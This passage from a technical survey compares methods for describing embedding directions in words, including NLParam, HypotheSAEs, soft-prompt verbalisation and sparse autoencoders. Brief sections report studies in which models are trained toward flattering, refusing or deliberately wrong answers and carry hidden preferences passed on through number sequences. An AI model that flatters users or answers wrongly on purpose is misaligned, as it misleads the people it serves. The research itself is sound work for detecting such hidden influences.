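One-hot embeddings, which give each text its own coordinate, would easily remove most of these limits. If a predicate is true of n texts, the direction with 1/√n in each of their coordinates and 0 elsewhere has a dot product of 1/√n with those texts and 0 with the others. This matches the predicate's denotation up to scale. Multiplying the weight by √n gives the same distribution over texts, so with free weights, one-hot directions are a relaxation in the strict sense.

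Yet one-hot embeddings did worse than neural embeddings in the benchmark, especially in clustering. Moving a one-hot direction towards 199 sports texts doesn't raise the score of the 200th. With neural embeddings, the same move raises it because the 200th text's embedding resembles the others.

Scale may explain part of the poor clustering result. With a fixed weight of 10, a one-hot direction that covers 200 texts evenly makes each of them only about twice as probable as the other texts. A neural direction with a gap of 0.5 makes them about 150 times as probable. Zhong and colleagues don't specify which finite weight they used for the directions. In the time-series model, where the weights can adjust, one-hot embeddings lost less performance.

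One-hot directions can perfectly represent "has an even number of characters", a useless predicate that the clustering loss would reward. Neural embeddings probably contain almost no trace of this predicate, which keeps the search away from it. But they would also keep the search away from a property an analyst cares about if the embedding model misses it. A language model could still suggest such a property after reading the texts, but the correlation ranking would tend to rank it low. The version of the algorithm without directions doesn't have that bias.

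## How much is lost when the direction is put back into words?

A direction can fit the data well and still get a poor description. The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because it compares only the final predicates with the reference ones. When the algorithm learned "music" instead of "artist", the direction may already have pointed towards music, or it may have pointed towards artists and the language model produced the wrong word.

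### Directions with no short description

If diners give low ratings both for rude staff and for food poisoning, the best single direction for predicting ratings will point partly towards each. If a direction mixes k unrelated and equally common concepts in equal parts, its dot products correlate with each concept's denotation at 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two concepts and 0.50 for four.

A longer predicate can match a mixture of two concepts more closely. If each concept is true of a tenth of the texts, "mentions rude staff or food poisoning" has a correlation of 0.97 with their equal mixture. But the language model has to identify both concepts from a small sample, and a vaguer phrase such as "complains about the restaurant" fits the same examples. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, note that automatic descriptions of autoencoder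 features also tend to be too broad and to ignore the possibility that a feature has several meanings.

Some mixing of concepts is hard to avoid, because people write about far more than 1,536 things and a space with 1,536 dimensions has room for only 1,536 directions at right angles to one another. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so the representations overlap and single directions become hard to interpret.

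A direction can also reflect quirks of the embedding. If complaints in a corpus happen to be longer than praise, and the embedding model encodes length slightly, the optimised direction will probably measure length as well. A predicate about complaints would then describe only part of what the direction measures.

### A bound on the loss

Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much predictive power a description can lose. Their result concerns a neuron that is either on or off for each text, a description that is either true or false of that text, and a target between 0 and 1, such as whether the speaker is a Republican. They measure predictiveness by the separation score S, the absolute difference between the average target when the neuron is on and when it is off. If Republicans gave 70 per cent of the speeches that turn a neuron on and 45 per cent of the rest, the neuron's separation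 is 0.25. A description's separation is defined the same way, with true and false in place of on and off.

Precision is the share of the description's texts on which the neuron is on. Recall is the share of the neuron's texts of which the description is true. The bound is

|S(description) − S(neuron)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / p,

where p is the smaller of two probabilities, that the neuron is off and that the description is false. Movva and colleagues call this a triangle inequality, by analogy with distances: if the description is close to the neuron and the neuron is close to the target, the description can't be very far from the target.

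Suppose precision and recall are both 0.8, and the neuron and the description are each on for 10 per cent of texts. Then p is 0.9 and the bound is 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22. If the neuron has a separation of 0.40, the description's separation is at least 0.18.

### Why the bound holds

Let a be 1 − precision and b be 1 − recall. Let y be the average target on texts that both the neuron and the description pick out, y_d the average on texts that only the description picks out, and y_n the average on texts that only the neuron picks out.

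The average target over all the description's texts is (1 − a)y + a y_d. Over all the neuron's texts it is (1 − b)y + b y_n. The difference between these averages is

(b − a)y + a y_d − b y_n.

Since the target lies between 0 and 1, this is largest when y_d is 1 and y_n is 0, which leaves (b − a)y + a. That expression moves from a to b as y goes from 0 to 1, so it never exceeds the larger of a and b, which is 1 − min(precision, recall), the numerator of the bound. Swapping the neuron and the description gives the same limit in the other direction.

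The separation also depends on the off texts, where the same argument applies. Among texts where the description is false, the neuron is on for a share b × Pr(neuron on) / Pr(description false), which is at most b(1 − p)/p. Among texts where the neuron is off, the description is true for a share of at most a(1 − p)/p. The averages over the off texts therefore differ by at most (1 − p)/p times the larger of a and b. Adding this to the limit for the on texts multiplies the larger of a and b by 1 + (1 − p)/p = 1/p.

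### What the bound guarantees in practice

The proof allows for the worst case, in which the description's mistakes fall on the texts where they matter most. If the corpus in the example above has 1,000 texts, the neuron and the description both pick out 80, the neuron alone picks out another 20, and the description alone picks out a different 20. The table keeps the neuron's separation at 0.40 and varies what happens on the 40 texts where the two disagree.

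| Target on the 40 texts | Separation of the description |
|---|---|
| 1 on all the neuron's 20, 0 on all the description's 20 | 0.18 |
| Depends only on whether the neuron is on | 0.31 |
| Same average in both groups of 20 | 0.40 |
| Depends only on whether the description is true | 0.51 |
| 0 on all the neuron's 20, 1 on all the description's 20 | 0.62 |

If the mistakes are unrelated to the target, the loss is 0.09 instead of 0.22. A description can even predict better than its neuron if the neuron is a noisy detector of the concept that matters.

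The guarantee is weak for the separations found in real data. Of the fifteen descriptions from Movva and colleagues that significantly predicted the party of a speaker in Congress, nine had a separation of 0.22 or less. If their neurons were about as predictive, precision and recall of 0.8 would guarantee nothing. The bound is also looser for common concepts, rising from 0.22 to 0.40 if the neuron and the description are each on for half the texts.

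### A version for graded directions

The proof does not require a neuron, so it also covers an optimised direction once we choose a threshold for its dot product. But the statistical models use the dot product itself, and applying a threshold discards some of that information. Movva and colleagues suspect that similar bounds hold for other measures of predictiveness. Such a bound does hold for correlation, which Zhong and colleagues use to rank their candidate predicates.

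A predicate that correlates well with a moderately predictive direction might still predict nothing about the target. If we subtract the average from each of two lists of numbers, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. The angle between the predicate and the target can be as large as the sum of their angles to the direction. Suppose the direction has a correlation of 0.5 with the target (60 degrees) and 0.8 with the predicate (37 degrees). The predicate and the target could then be 97 degrees apart, a correlation of −0.12. Raising the predicate's correlation with the direction to 0.95 would guarantee a correlation of at least 0.20 with the target.

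Yes/no answers often can't match the dot products that closely. If the dot products follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is 0.80, for a predicate that is true of exactly the half of the texts with the highest dot products. For a predicate that is true of exactly the top tenth, the correlation is 0.58. The maximum is higher if the dot products form two separate clumps, as they might for a clear-cut topic.

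The likely loss is again smaller than the worst case. If the target rises in proportion to the dot product and the predicate adds no information of its own, the correlations multiply, so correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.40.

### Losses measured on autoencoder neurons

More faithful descriptions also predicted star ratings better. For each of the 20 neurons with ten descriptions, Movva and colleagues used F1 to choose the best and worst description, then fitted one regression to the best descriptions and another to the worst. On 10,000 new Yelp reviews, the best descriptions explained 76 per cent of the variance in star ratings and the worst explained 61 per cent. For 17 of the 20 neurons, the best description was also the better predictor on its own. Because F1 doesn't use the ratings, the gain came from matching the neurons more closely.

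They also traced where predictive power disappears between the embeddings and the final descriptions. At each of four stages they fitted a regression to predict the target, using

1. the text embeddings,
2. all the autoencoder's neurons, of which there were 288 to 4,096 depending on the dataset,
3. the 20 neurons chosen as predictors, and
4. GPT-4o-mini's yes/no answers for the 20 descriptions.

Only the step from the third stage to the fourth involves words. On Yelp, R² fell by 0.06 at that step, while the earlier stages kept most of the predictive power. On speeches in Congress, performance didn't fall at that step, and the only drop came from using 20 neurons instead of all 4,096. On news headlines, where the task was to predict which of two got more clicks, the largest drop was 0.08 in AUC, between the embeddings and the full set of neurons. A larger autoencoder didn't help, perhaps because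 there were only about 14,000 headlines to learn from.

Movva and colleagues give three possible reasons for the loss on Yelp. The descriptions may be imperfect, GPT-4o-mini may apply them wrongly, or yes/no answers may be too coarse for activations that vary by degree. Coarseness seems likely to contribute, since enthusiasm, annoyance and star ratings all come in degrees. A simple test would be to have GPT-4o-mini rate from 0 to 10 how well each description fits a review.

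They treat the absence of a loss on Congress as stronger evidence than it is that the descriptions match the neurons very closely. Faithful descriptions would predict about as well as their neurons, but so could less faithful ones, if some predict better than their neurons and make up for others that predict worse. A description could predict better than its neuron because GPT-4o-mini works from the words of each excerpt and might detect signs of party that the embedding missed.

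An optimised direction would probably lose more than these neurons do when put back into words. The Yelp autoencoder has to rebuild each review's embedding from only 32 of its 1,024 neurons, which encourages each neuron to represent one recognisable concept. Optimising a direction involves no comparable constraint that would push it towards a single concept.

### Prompts that read as the wrong text

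Optimised prompts offer more evidence about turning vectors into words. A language model first converts each word of its prompt into a vector. In prompt tuning, researchers optimise those vectors directly while keeping the model fixed, which produces a "soft prompt". An obvious way to put a soft prompt into words is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding has the highest dot product with it.

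In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that this reading can be almost anything. They took five classification tasks and 62 target texts unrelated to them, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large corpus. For each pair of task and text, they optimised a soft prompt for GPT-2 Large, starting from the target text. The loss combined the task error with a small penalty for moving away from the target text's word embeddings. They also optimised prompts of the same length without the penalty.

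| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with it | Word overlap with the target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98% |
| Film reviews, five levels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 96% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86% |

One soft prompt, read word for word, was a line of code that keeps an integer within a range. Using it to sort film reviews into five levels gave 50.5 per cent accuracy, matching a typical prompt trained without the penalty. True task definitions were no easier to use as target texts than irrelevant texts. Accuracy fell on average by 1.6 per cent of its value with the definitions and by 1.5 per cent with the irrelevant texts.

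Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons for this. Infinitely many vectors have the same nearest word, so a soft prompt can change a great deal while still mapping to the same words, and a deep network can respond very differently to vectors that lie close together. Consistent with this, the loss of accuracy on film reviews shrank from 1.2 per cent for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 per cent for the largest. The method worked poorly for four-word prompts, which leave little room to adjust.

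These misleading prompts were produced deliberately, using a penalty that pulled them towards a line of code. Ordinary prompt tuning has no such penalty. Even so, the result means that a soft prompt's nearest words are weak evidence of what it does. Running those words as a prompt would expose the problem, since GPT-2 wouldn't classify film reviews after reading a line of code.

### New words that a model describes itself

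Later work does run the words through a model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added made-up words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They optimised only the new words' embeddings, so that "Give me a ___ answer" would produce a certain kind of answer, such as a flattering or very short one. Each word had 2,100 training examples, and its embedding started from that of a neutral word such as "accurate".

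They then asked Gemma what the word meant. In one version, Gemma listed synonyms. In another, it answered twelve open questions, such as what kind of responses the word refers to, and a larger model summarised the answers as an instruction. To test a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the made-up word and measured how much of the behaviour it reproduced. In the table, 0 per cent is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100 per cent is the behaviour in the training examples.

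| Kind of answer | Made-up word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overuses the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refuses | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions lost little on average, and all of that loss comes from the row for overuse of "like". Without that row, the averages would be 90 per cent for the made-up words and 92 per cent for the descriptions. The first synonym on Gemma's list reached only 25 per cent on average, so the length of the description matters a lot. Zhong and colleagues' benchmark uses short predicates such as "has a topic of sports", while the WildChat prompt also called for an explanation and an example. The longer format might therefore lose less.

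However, recovering the behaviour doesn't prove that a description is right. The description of wrong answers was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters, misspell things and cut its answers short. It scored higher than the training examples, even though a reader would expect it to produce gibberish rather than incorrect answers.

Some synonyms make no sense to people. An early experiment found the synonym "lack" for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they pass the test but would mislead a human reader.

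### Soft prompts that a model puts into words

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried to recover a whole hidden prompt from a model's replies. They prompted the model, Qwen2.5-7B, to love a certain animal and had it continue number sequences. Its 10,000 replies contain only numbers, but training another copy of the model on them can pass on the preference.

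SALVE optimises a soft prompt of 128 vectors so that the model predicts the number sequences well. It puts these vectors where the model's standing instructions normally go, then asks the model to repeat its instructions. The model writes them one sentence at a time. At each step, SALVE tests 64 continuations on 256 of the training examples and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

In theory, this should work. The expected loss of any prompt is a constant plus a measure of how far the distribution of replies under that prompt is from the distribution under the original prompt. This measure is never negative and is zero for the original prompt, so no other prompt can have a lower expected loss. A perfect search with unlimited data would therefore find the original wording or one with exactly the same effect.

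Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times for each of four animals.

| Prompt | Loss on the numbers | How often the model prefers the animal | Runs that name the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| None | 0.523 | 4% | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| Best search without a soft prompt put into words | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |

The recovered prompts close about three quarters of the gap in loss between no prompt and the original. The method in the last row replaces the choice of each word with a probability distribution and optimises that. Its loss was nearly as low, but its prompts were gibberish. Six other methods that searched over words, including one in which a language model proposed prompts and was given their scores, never named the animal either. A low loss was not enough to identify the meaning, and recovering it depended on having the model write the prompt.

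SALVE did much worse when the data came from a model that had been given its preference by a vector added to its internal activations, rather than by a sentence. Across three models and nine animals, it named the animal in 22 of 108 runs. The harder models and animals in this experiment don't fully explain the drop, because SALVE succeeded in only 8 of 16 runs for Qwen2.5-7B and the same four animals as before. Choosing the best of many complete prompts, without checking each sentence along the way, found the animal in only 9 of the 108 runs.

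The wording can also contain things that aren't in the data. From preference data selected to encourage flattery, one model recovered a prompt containing a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". On randomly selected preference data, the recovered prompts were nearly always generic, so the flattery came from the data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well why models can describe soft prompts.

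### How a direction differs from a soft prompt

A soft prompt passes through a deep network, but a direction enters the statistical model through a single dot product, which rules out the extreme form of waywardness. If a direction has a cosine of 0.99 with the embedding of "is about sports", the two vectors' dot products with any text differ by at most 0.14, so the direction can't rank texts by whether they contain code instead. A weight of 10 could still turn that difference into a fourfold difference in a text's relative probability. At a cosine of 0.5, the dot products could differ by as much as 1. A phrase is therefore good evidence of a direction's meaning only when their vectors are very close.

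A direction also leaves much less room for accidental solutions than a soft prompt does. A direction in the embedding space that Movva and colleagues used has 1,536 adjustable numbers, while a soft prompt of 128 vectors for Qwen2.5-7B has about 459,000.

The disadvantage of a direction in a text-embedding space is that you can't ask a language model what it means. The direction usually belongs to a different network, so the language model has to infer its meaning from sample texts. A soft prompt takes the place of ordinary words in the model's input, so the model can respond to it as it would to words.

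The answer is easier to check, though, because a predicate makes a claim about each text, and a person can read a few texts and see whether the claim is true. A prompt only has to produce the right behaviour, so "lack" could pass as a word for brevity. A language model normally computes the denotations, so a predicate could in principle have a private meaning for that model too, but comparing the model's answers with a person's would reveal this.

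The contrast between SALVE's two experiments probably carries over to directions. In Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, as in the experiment with a hidden sentence, a short phrase for each topic certainly exists, because reference predicates such as "has a topic of sports" define the correct answer. There may be no such phrase for star ratings or people's preferences between chatbots. Putting a direction into words is therefore likely to lose more in real applications than in the benchmark.

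## How does the method compare with dictionary learning?

When the target is a star rating or a speaker's party, the best single direction may blend several concepts that no short phrase covers. Dictionary learning tries to avoid this by first learning a large collection of directions from the texts alone. It then uses regression to select those that predict the target. Movva and colleagues call their version HypotheSAEs, and they compared it directly with NLParam.

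### A sparse autoencoder on text embeddings

The collection of directions is called a dictionary, and HypotheSAEs learns it with a top-k sparse autoencoder. An encoder turns a text's embedding e into M activations, one for each direction:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc)).

W_enc is a matrix with one row per direction, and b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. TopK keeps the k largest of the M numbers and sets the others to zero. ReLU then sets any remaining negative numbers to zero. A decoder rebuilds the embedding by adding up the directions d₁ to d_M, weighted by their activations:

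ê = z₁d₁ + … + z_M d_M + b_dec.

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the squared distance ‖e − ê‖² across the corpus, without using the target. Movva and colleagues keep every direction at length 1, for much the same reason as in NLParam.

Suppose the dictionary for the four texts in the earlier example contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), which are the embeddings of the football report, the court ruling and the election. If k is 1, the autoencoder can rebuild those three texts exactly. The footballer's trial, at (0.8, 0.6), has dot products of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 with the three directions. Keeping only the largest rebuilds it as (0.8, 0), with a squared error of 0.36.

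If k is 2, the trial is rebuilt exactly as 0.8 of sports plus 0.6 of law. But plain dot products would no longer rebuild the court ruling correctly, because it has a dot product of 1 with its own direction and 0.8 with the election's. Adding both gives (−0.48, 1.64), a squared error of 0.64. This is why the encoder has its own weights and offsets. With suitable values, it can keep the election direction off for the court ruling, and all four texts are then rebuilt exactly.

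A neuron that never makes the top k gets no gradient, so it would stay useless. Movva and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss, which trains neurons idle for 256 steps on the error left by the active ones.

M and k determine how specific the concepts are. With 16 neurons and k = 4, an autoencoder for restaurant reviews might have one neuron for any mention of price. With 32 neurons it might have separate ones for high and low prices, and raising k to 8 might add a concept as minor as the number of exclamation marks. The autoencoders in the comparison ranged from 32 neurons with k = 4, for Wikipedia articles, to 4,096 neurons with k = 32, for speeches in Congress.

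### Fitting directions or selecting them

NLParam fits a few directions to the user's question. For example, to find 20 predicates that predict a speaker's party, it optimises 20 directions, using the party labels to fit each one from the first step.

HypotheSAEs uses the label only after the dictionary is finished. Let Z be a table of activations with one row per text and one column per neuron, and let y be the list of targets. The method fits a regression called the lasso, which chooses the coefficients θ that minimise

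(1/N) ‖y − Zθ‖² + λ ‖θ‖₁,

where N is the number of texts and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty charges λ for each unit of coefficient, however small the coefficient is, so a neuron that improves the fit by less than this gets a coefficient of exactly zero. Movva and colleagues search for the λ that leaves as many non-zero coefficients as the user wants hypotheses. A language model then describes those neurons.

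The order of these steps greatly affects how much computation each method needs. NLParam needs the denotation of every candidate predicate on every training text. HypotheSAEs uses activations for selection, which take almost no computation, and asks a language model about only 200 texts for each candidate description. For a second question about the same corpus, such as which speeches come from senators, HypotheSAEs would need only a new regression and new descriptions, while NLParam would have to start again.

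The drawback of dictionary learning is that the lasso can select only from what the dictionary contains. An optimised direction can use any property that the embedding encodes linearly, including a faint one that contributes almost nothing to reconstructing the embedding. An autoencoder is trained for reconstruction, so it may not devote a neuron to such a property. This may explain why Movva and colleagues found that the autoencoder lost a good deal of the embeddings' predictive power on news headlines.

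### The results

The comparison also included HypoGeniC, a prompting method, and BERTopic, a topic model that clusters text embeddings. Movva and colleagues used the lasso to choose the predictive BERTopic clusters and had a language model label them.

On the recovery tasks, F1 measures how well each method's predicates match the separate topics behind a single yes/no label. On the real datasets, each method produced 20 hypotheses about what predicts clicks on a headline, a Yelp review's rating, and the party of a speaker in Congress.

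| | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, Wikipedia, 5 topics | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| F1, Wikipedia, 15 topics | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| F1, Bills, 5 topics | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | 45 | 23 | 24 | 20 |
| Cost on Congress | $1.29 | $0.19 | $69.92 | $11.02 |
| Minutes on Congress | 18 | 3 | 905 | 575 |

BERTopic recovers topics nearly as well as HypotheSAEs, and on Bills its labels were closer in wording to the true ones. Most of the gap between HypotheSAEs and NLParam on these tasks therefore doesn't depend on using an autoencoder. Any method that groups the texts by content before using the label seems to have a large advantage.

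The difference between HypotheSAEs and BERTopic is clearer on the real datasets, especially the headlines, where 15 of the 20 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with only one from BERTopic. Surprise or embarrassment can appear in headlines on many subjects, so a method that assigns each headline to a single topic can easily miss them.

A hypothesis counted as significant if it improved the prediction on held-out texts in a regression that included all 20 hypotheses, at a threshold of 0.0025. This test penalises duplicates but doesn't eliminate them. Six of the fifteen significant hypotheses that HypotheSAEs found on Yelp are about bad staff or service, so the total of 45 overstates how many different things it discovered.

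HypotheSAEs also produces more specific hypotheses. For Congress, NLParam's hypotheses include "expresses strong patriotism" and "includes numerical data", while HypotheSAEs found "criticizes tax breaks or advantages for the wealthy". HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs (R² of 0.78 against 0.76), but partly through predicates that nearly restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience".

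Movva and colleagues also checked whether their findings went beyond earlier research. Of the 100 hypotheses they generated about Congress, 33 were significant, and 28 remained significant after they controlled for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other. For headlines, all 15 significant hypotheses remained significant in a similar check against five hypotheses from a previous study that also used a language model.

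### How fair was the comparison?

The researchers who ran this comparison also invented HypotheSAEs, one of the methods compared. They took some care over NLParam. They discussed it with Zhong, ran his public code, and trained it on up to 20,000 texts, whereas the original NLParam experiments used at most 4,748. But several of their choices favoured HypotheSAEs.

The single label in the recovery tasks probably matters most, because it gives optimised directions little reason to separate the topics. Suppose there are five equally common topics and a predicate is true of exactly the texts labelled 1. It predicts the label perfectly, but it is five times as broad as any one topic, so its F1 with each topic is only 2 / (1 + 5) = 0.33. With fifteen topics, it is 2 / (1 + 15) = 0.13. A method could therefore succeed completely at the task its loss measures and still score about as badly as NLParam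 did.

NLParam didn't succeed at that task either, though. Together, its predicates predicted the label with an AUC of 0.69 on the five-topic Wikipedia task, 0.77 with fifteen topics and 0.74 on Bills, compared with 0.84, 0.84 and 0.89 for HypotheSAEs. The target's design explains this difference less easily, because here the methods are judged on the label itself.

NLParam's clustering model needs no labels, so it would have made sense to cluster the texts with it and then use the lasso to select among the clusters, as Movva and colleagues did with BERTopic. Nobody seems to have tried this.

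The methods were also tuned unevenly. Movva and colleagues chose M and k for HypotheSAEs on each dataset by validation performance, and they tried six minimum cluster sizes for BERTopic. They left NLParam mostly at its defaults, including ten refinement steps, which can replace at most ten of the 20 predicates. For HypotheSAEs, they also chose which texts to show the language model so that the descriptions would be about as specific as the known topics. Someone exploring an unfamiliar corpus wouldn't know how specific the descriptions should be.

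The difference in cost is the most solid result, although its size depends on how many speeches NLParam processes. NLParam used nearly all its tokens to compute denotations for 20,000 speeches, so a sample of 2,000 would have cost a fraction as much. HypotheSAEs would still have been cheaper, even though it learned from 114,000 speeches.

Xu and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs independently, as a baseline for their own method. In their test with planted differences in social policy, ordinary lasso selection had an F1 of 0.39 when the relevant bills were evenly spread, about the same as the better of two direct prompts. When those bills were scarce in one set, it scored 0.23. That beat the prompts, but a language model given an arbitrary split of the texts also scored 0.23 by naming common subjects. The test is harsh, since the lasso had no input indicating that only social policy counted. Still,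 the result suggests that the large margins in the original comparison won't carry over to every task.

### The case against autoencoders

Most research on sparse autoencoders applies them to a language model's internal activations, and much of it since early 2025 has been discouraging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect a known concept from the activations. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus classifiers built on autoencoder neurons.

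With plenty of data, an autoencoder was chosen from the larger set for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoders to help when data were scarce or one answer was rare, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful neurons should be hard to overfit. On average, autoencoders made no difference in those cases. In direct comparisons, ordinary logistic regression did better than autoencoders when training examples were mislabelled and when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts.

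A second complaint is that the dictionary changes from one run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 neurons on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared just 30 per cent of their features. Top-k autoencoders, the type HypotheSAEs uses, were less stable than an older type.

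Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that differences between runs matter less than they seem to. The features that reappear in most runs account for most of the reconstruction of the activations. The unstable features matter little individually, and groups of them tend to cover the same small region of the space in each run but divide it differently. One run might split complaints about staff into rudeness and slowness, and another into waiters and managers. Either split could be useful to someone looking for hypotheses, though it would not be the only correct way to list the concepts.

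Training on more data makes learned dictionaries more stable, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million activation vectors. Training on 5 million vectors was enough to reconstruct the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of the features closely matched the reference. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. HypotheSAEs trains on one vector per text, which is at most 200,000 in these experiments, but its dictionaries are also much smaller, so it is hard to guess how stable they are. Training several with different seeds would test this and take minutes.

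The third complaint is more fundamental. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trained dictionary is much better than a random one. One experiment used artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions. The fourth, the top-k type, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the directions that each type recovered were common ones. In an easier version where all the directions were equally common, the top-k type recovered 99.9 per cent.

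This reflects fairly well on HypotheSAEs, which uses the type that performed best, but it also suggests that the dictionary may never include rare concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, keeping the autoencoders' directions close to random starting points. These autoencoders scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, on how well a language model's descriptions of their neurons predicted the neurons' activity. On probing with a single neuron, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. With tens of thousands of neurons, some will match almost any concept by chance.

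"Close to random" is a loose description, however, because each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that has turned that far can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its start, and in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly every direction is almost at right angles to a random start. These dictionaries could therefore still learn a lot. Completely frozen directions, which are a stricter test, explained 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary autoencoder, but in one setting they matched its probing score of 0.70.

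Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. The same check would be easy to run on HypotheSAEs. If 4,096 frozen random directions gave nearly as many significant hypotheses about Congress, then the embeddings and the lasso, rather than the learned directions, would account for most of the method's success.

### Known and unknown concepts

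Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), the team behind HypotheSAEs, respond to the probing results in *Position*, arguing that the negative findings concern tasks where the concept is an input. A user who wants to detect mentions of dogs already knows what to look for, so a classifier trained on the original activations, or a prompt, will usually do better than an autoencoder, whose reconstruction of the activations can't contain more information than the originals. When the concept is the output, as in "what predicts clicks?", a classifier for a known concept doesn't help, but an autoencoder provides a usefully long list of candidates that is still short enough to search.

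They add that unreliable neurons do less harm in this second kind of task. Once a neuron has led to the predicate "mentions being surprised or shocked", a language model can apply it to the texts, and the neuron's activations no longer matter. If the predicate is wrong, the check on held-out data will usually reveal it.

This seems right, and it answers most of the worry about unstable dictionaries. But checking hypotheses only catches false ones and can't recover a concept that the dictionary left out. The argument supports NLParam equally well, since an optimised direction is also a source of suggestions that a language model then tests. So it explains why autoencoders can be useful despite the probing results, but gives no reason to prefer them to directions fitted to the question. The main evidence for choosing between them is still the head-to-head comparison.

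Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, reach a compatible view by way of mathematics. They assume that a text's embedding is a sum of topic directions with non-negative strengths, a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, plus normally distributed noise. As in the time-series loss, the normal distribution contributes a squared distance. If large total strengths are exponentially less likely than small ones, the negative logarithm of that assumption is proportional to the sum of the strengths. Finding the most probable strengths then means minimising

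‖e − Σ aₖdₖ‖² / 2σ² + β Σ aₖ,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and β sets how quickly large strengths become improbable. This is the loss of an autoencoder that uses a penalty to keep its activations sparse, and a similar argument covers the top-k type. On this account, a neuron represents a theme that runs through the corpus, which helps to explain why BERTopic came so close on the recovery tasks.

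### Uses in data analysis

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders in the way that Peng and colleagues recommend. It takes an existing autoencoder with about 65,000 neurons, trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, runs each document through Llama, and records each autoencoder neuron's highest activation in the document. The neurons already have descriptions, so comparing two collections of texts mostly means finding which neurons are active more often in one than in the other.

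They compared chatbots' answers in this way and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the question about 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. A language model asked to propose the differences found smaller ones and cost two to eight times as much. In another test, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder's neurons identified the combinations, while a language model given all the texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts. They also traced a pattern in the answers of the model Tulu-3 to its training data, where maths problems in a particular format appeared with the phrase "I hope it is correct".

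An autoencoder trained on a language model's activations processes every token, so it may detect a single emoji or phrase that an embedding of the whole document barely encodes. But it requires running a large model on each document, and its dictionary covers text in general, whereas HypotheSAEs learns a small one for the corpus being studied.

Economists have also used this idea. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines autoencoders, which can generate very many hypotheses at once, with statistical tests designed to handle that many.

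### Selecting within groups

A predicate can predict the target for an uninteresting reason. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker that HypotheSAEs found in congressional speeches was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a procedural request. Republicans held the majority in those years and ran the schedule. Xu and colleagues give another example from earlier research, where talk of national parks predicted party because public land is unevenly distributed among the states.

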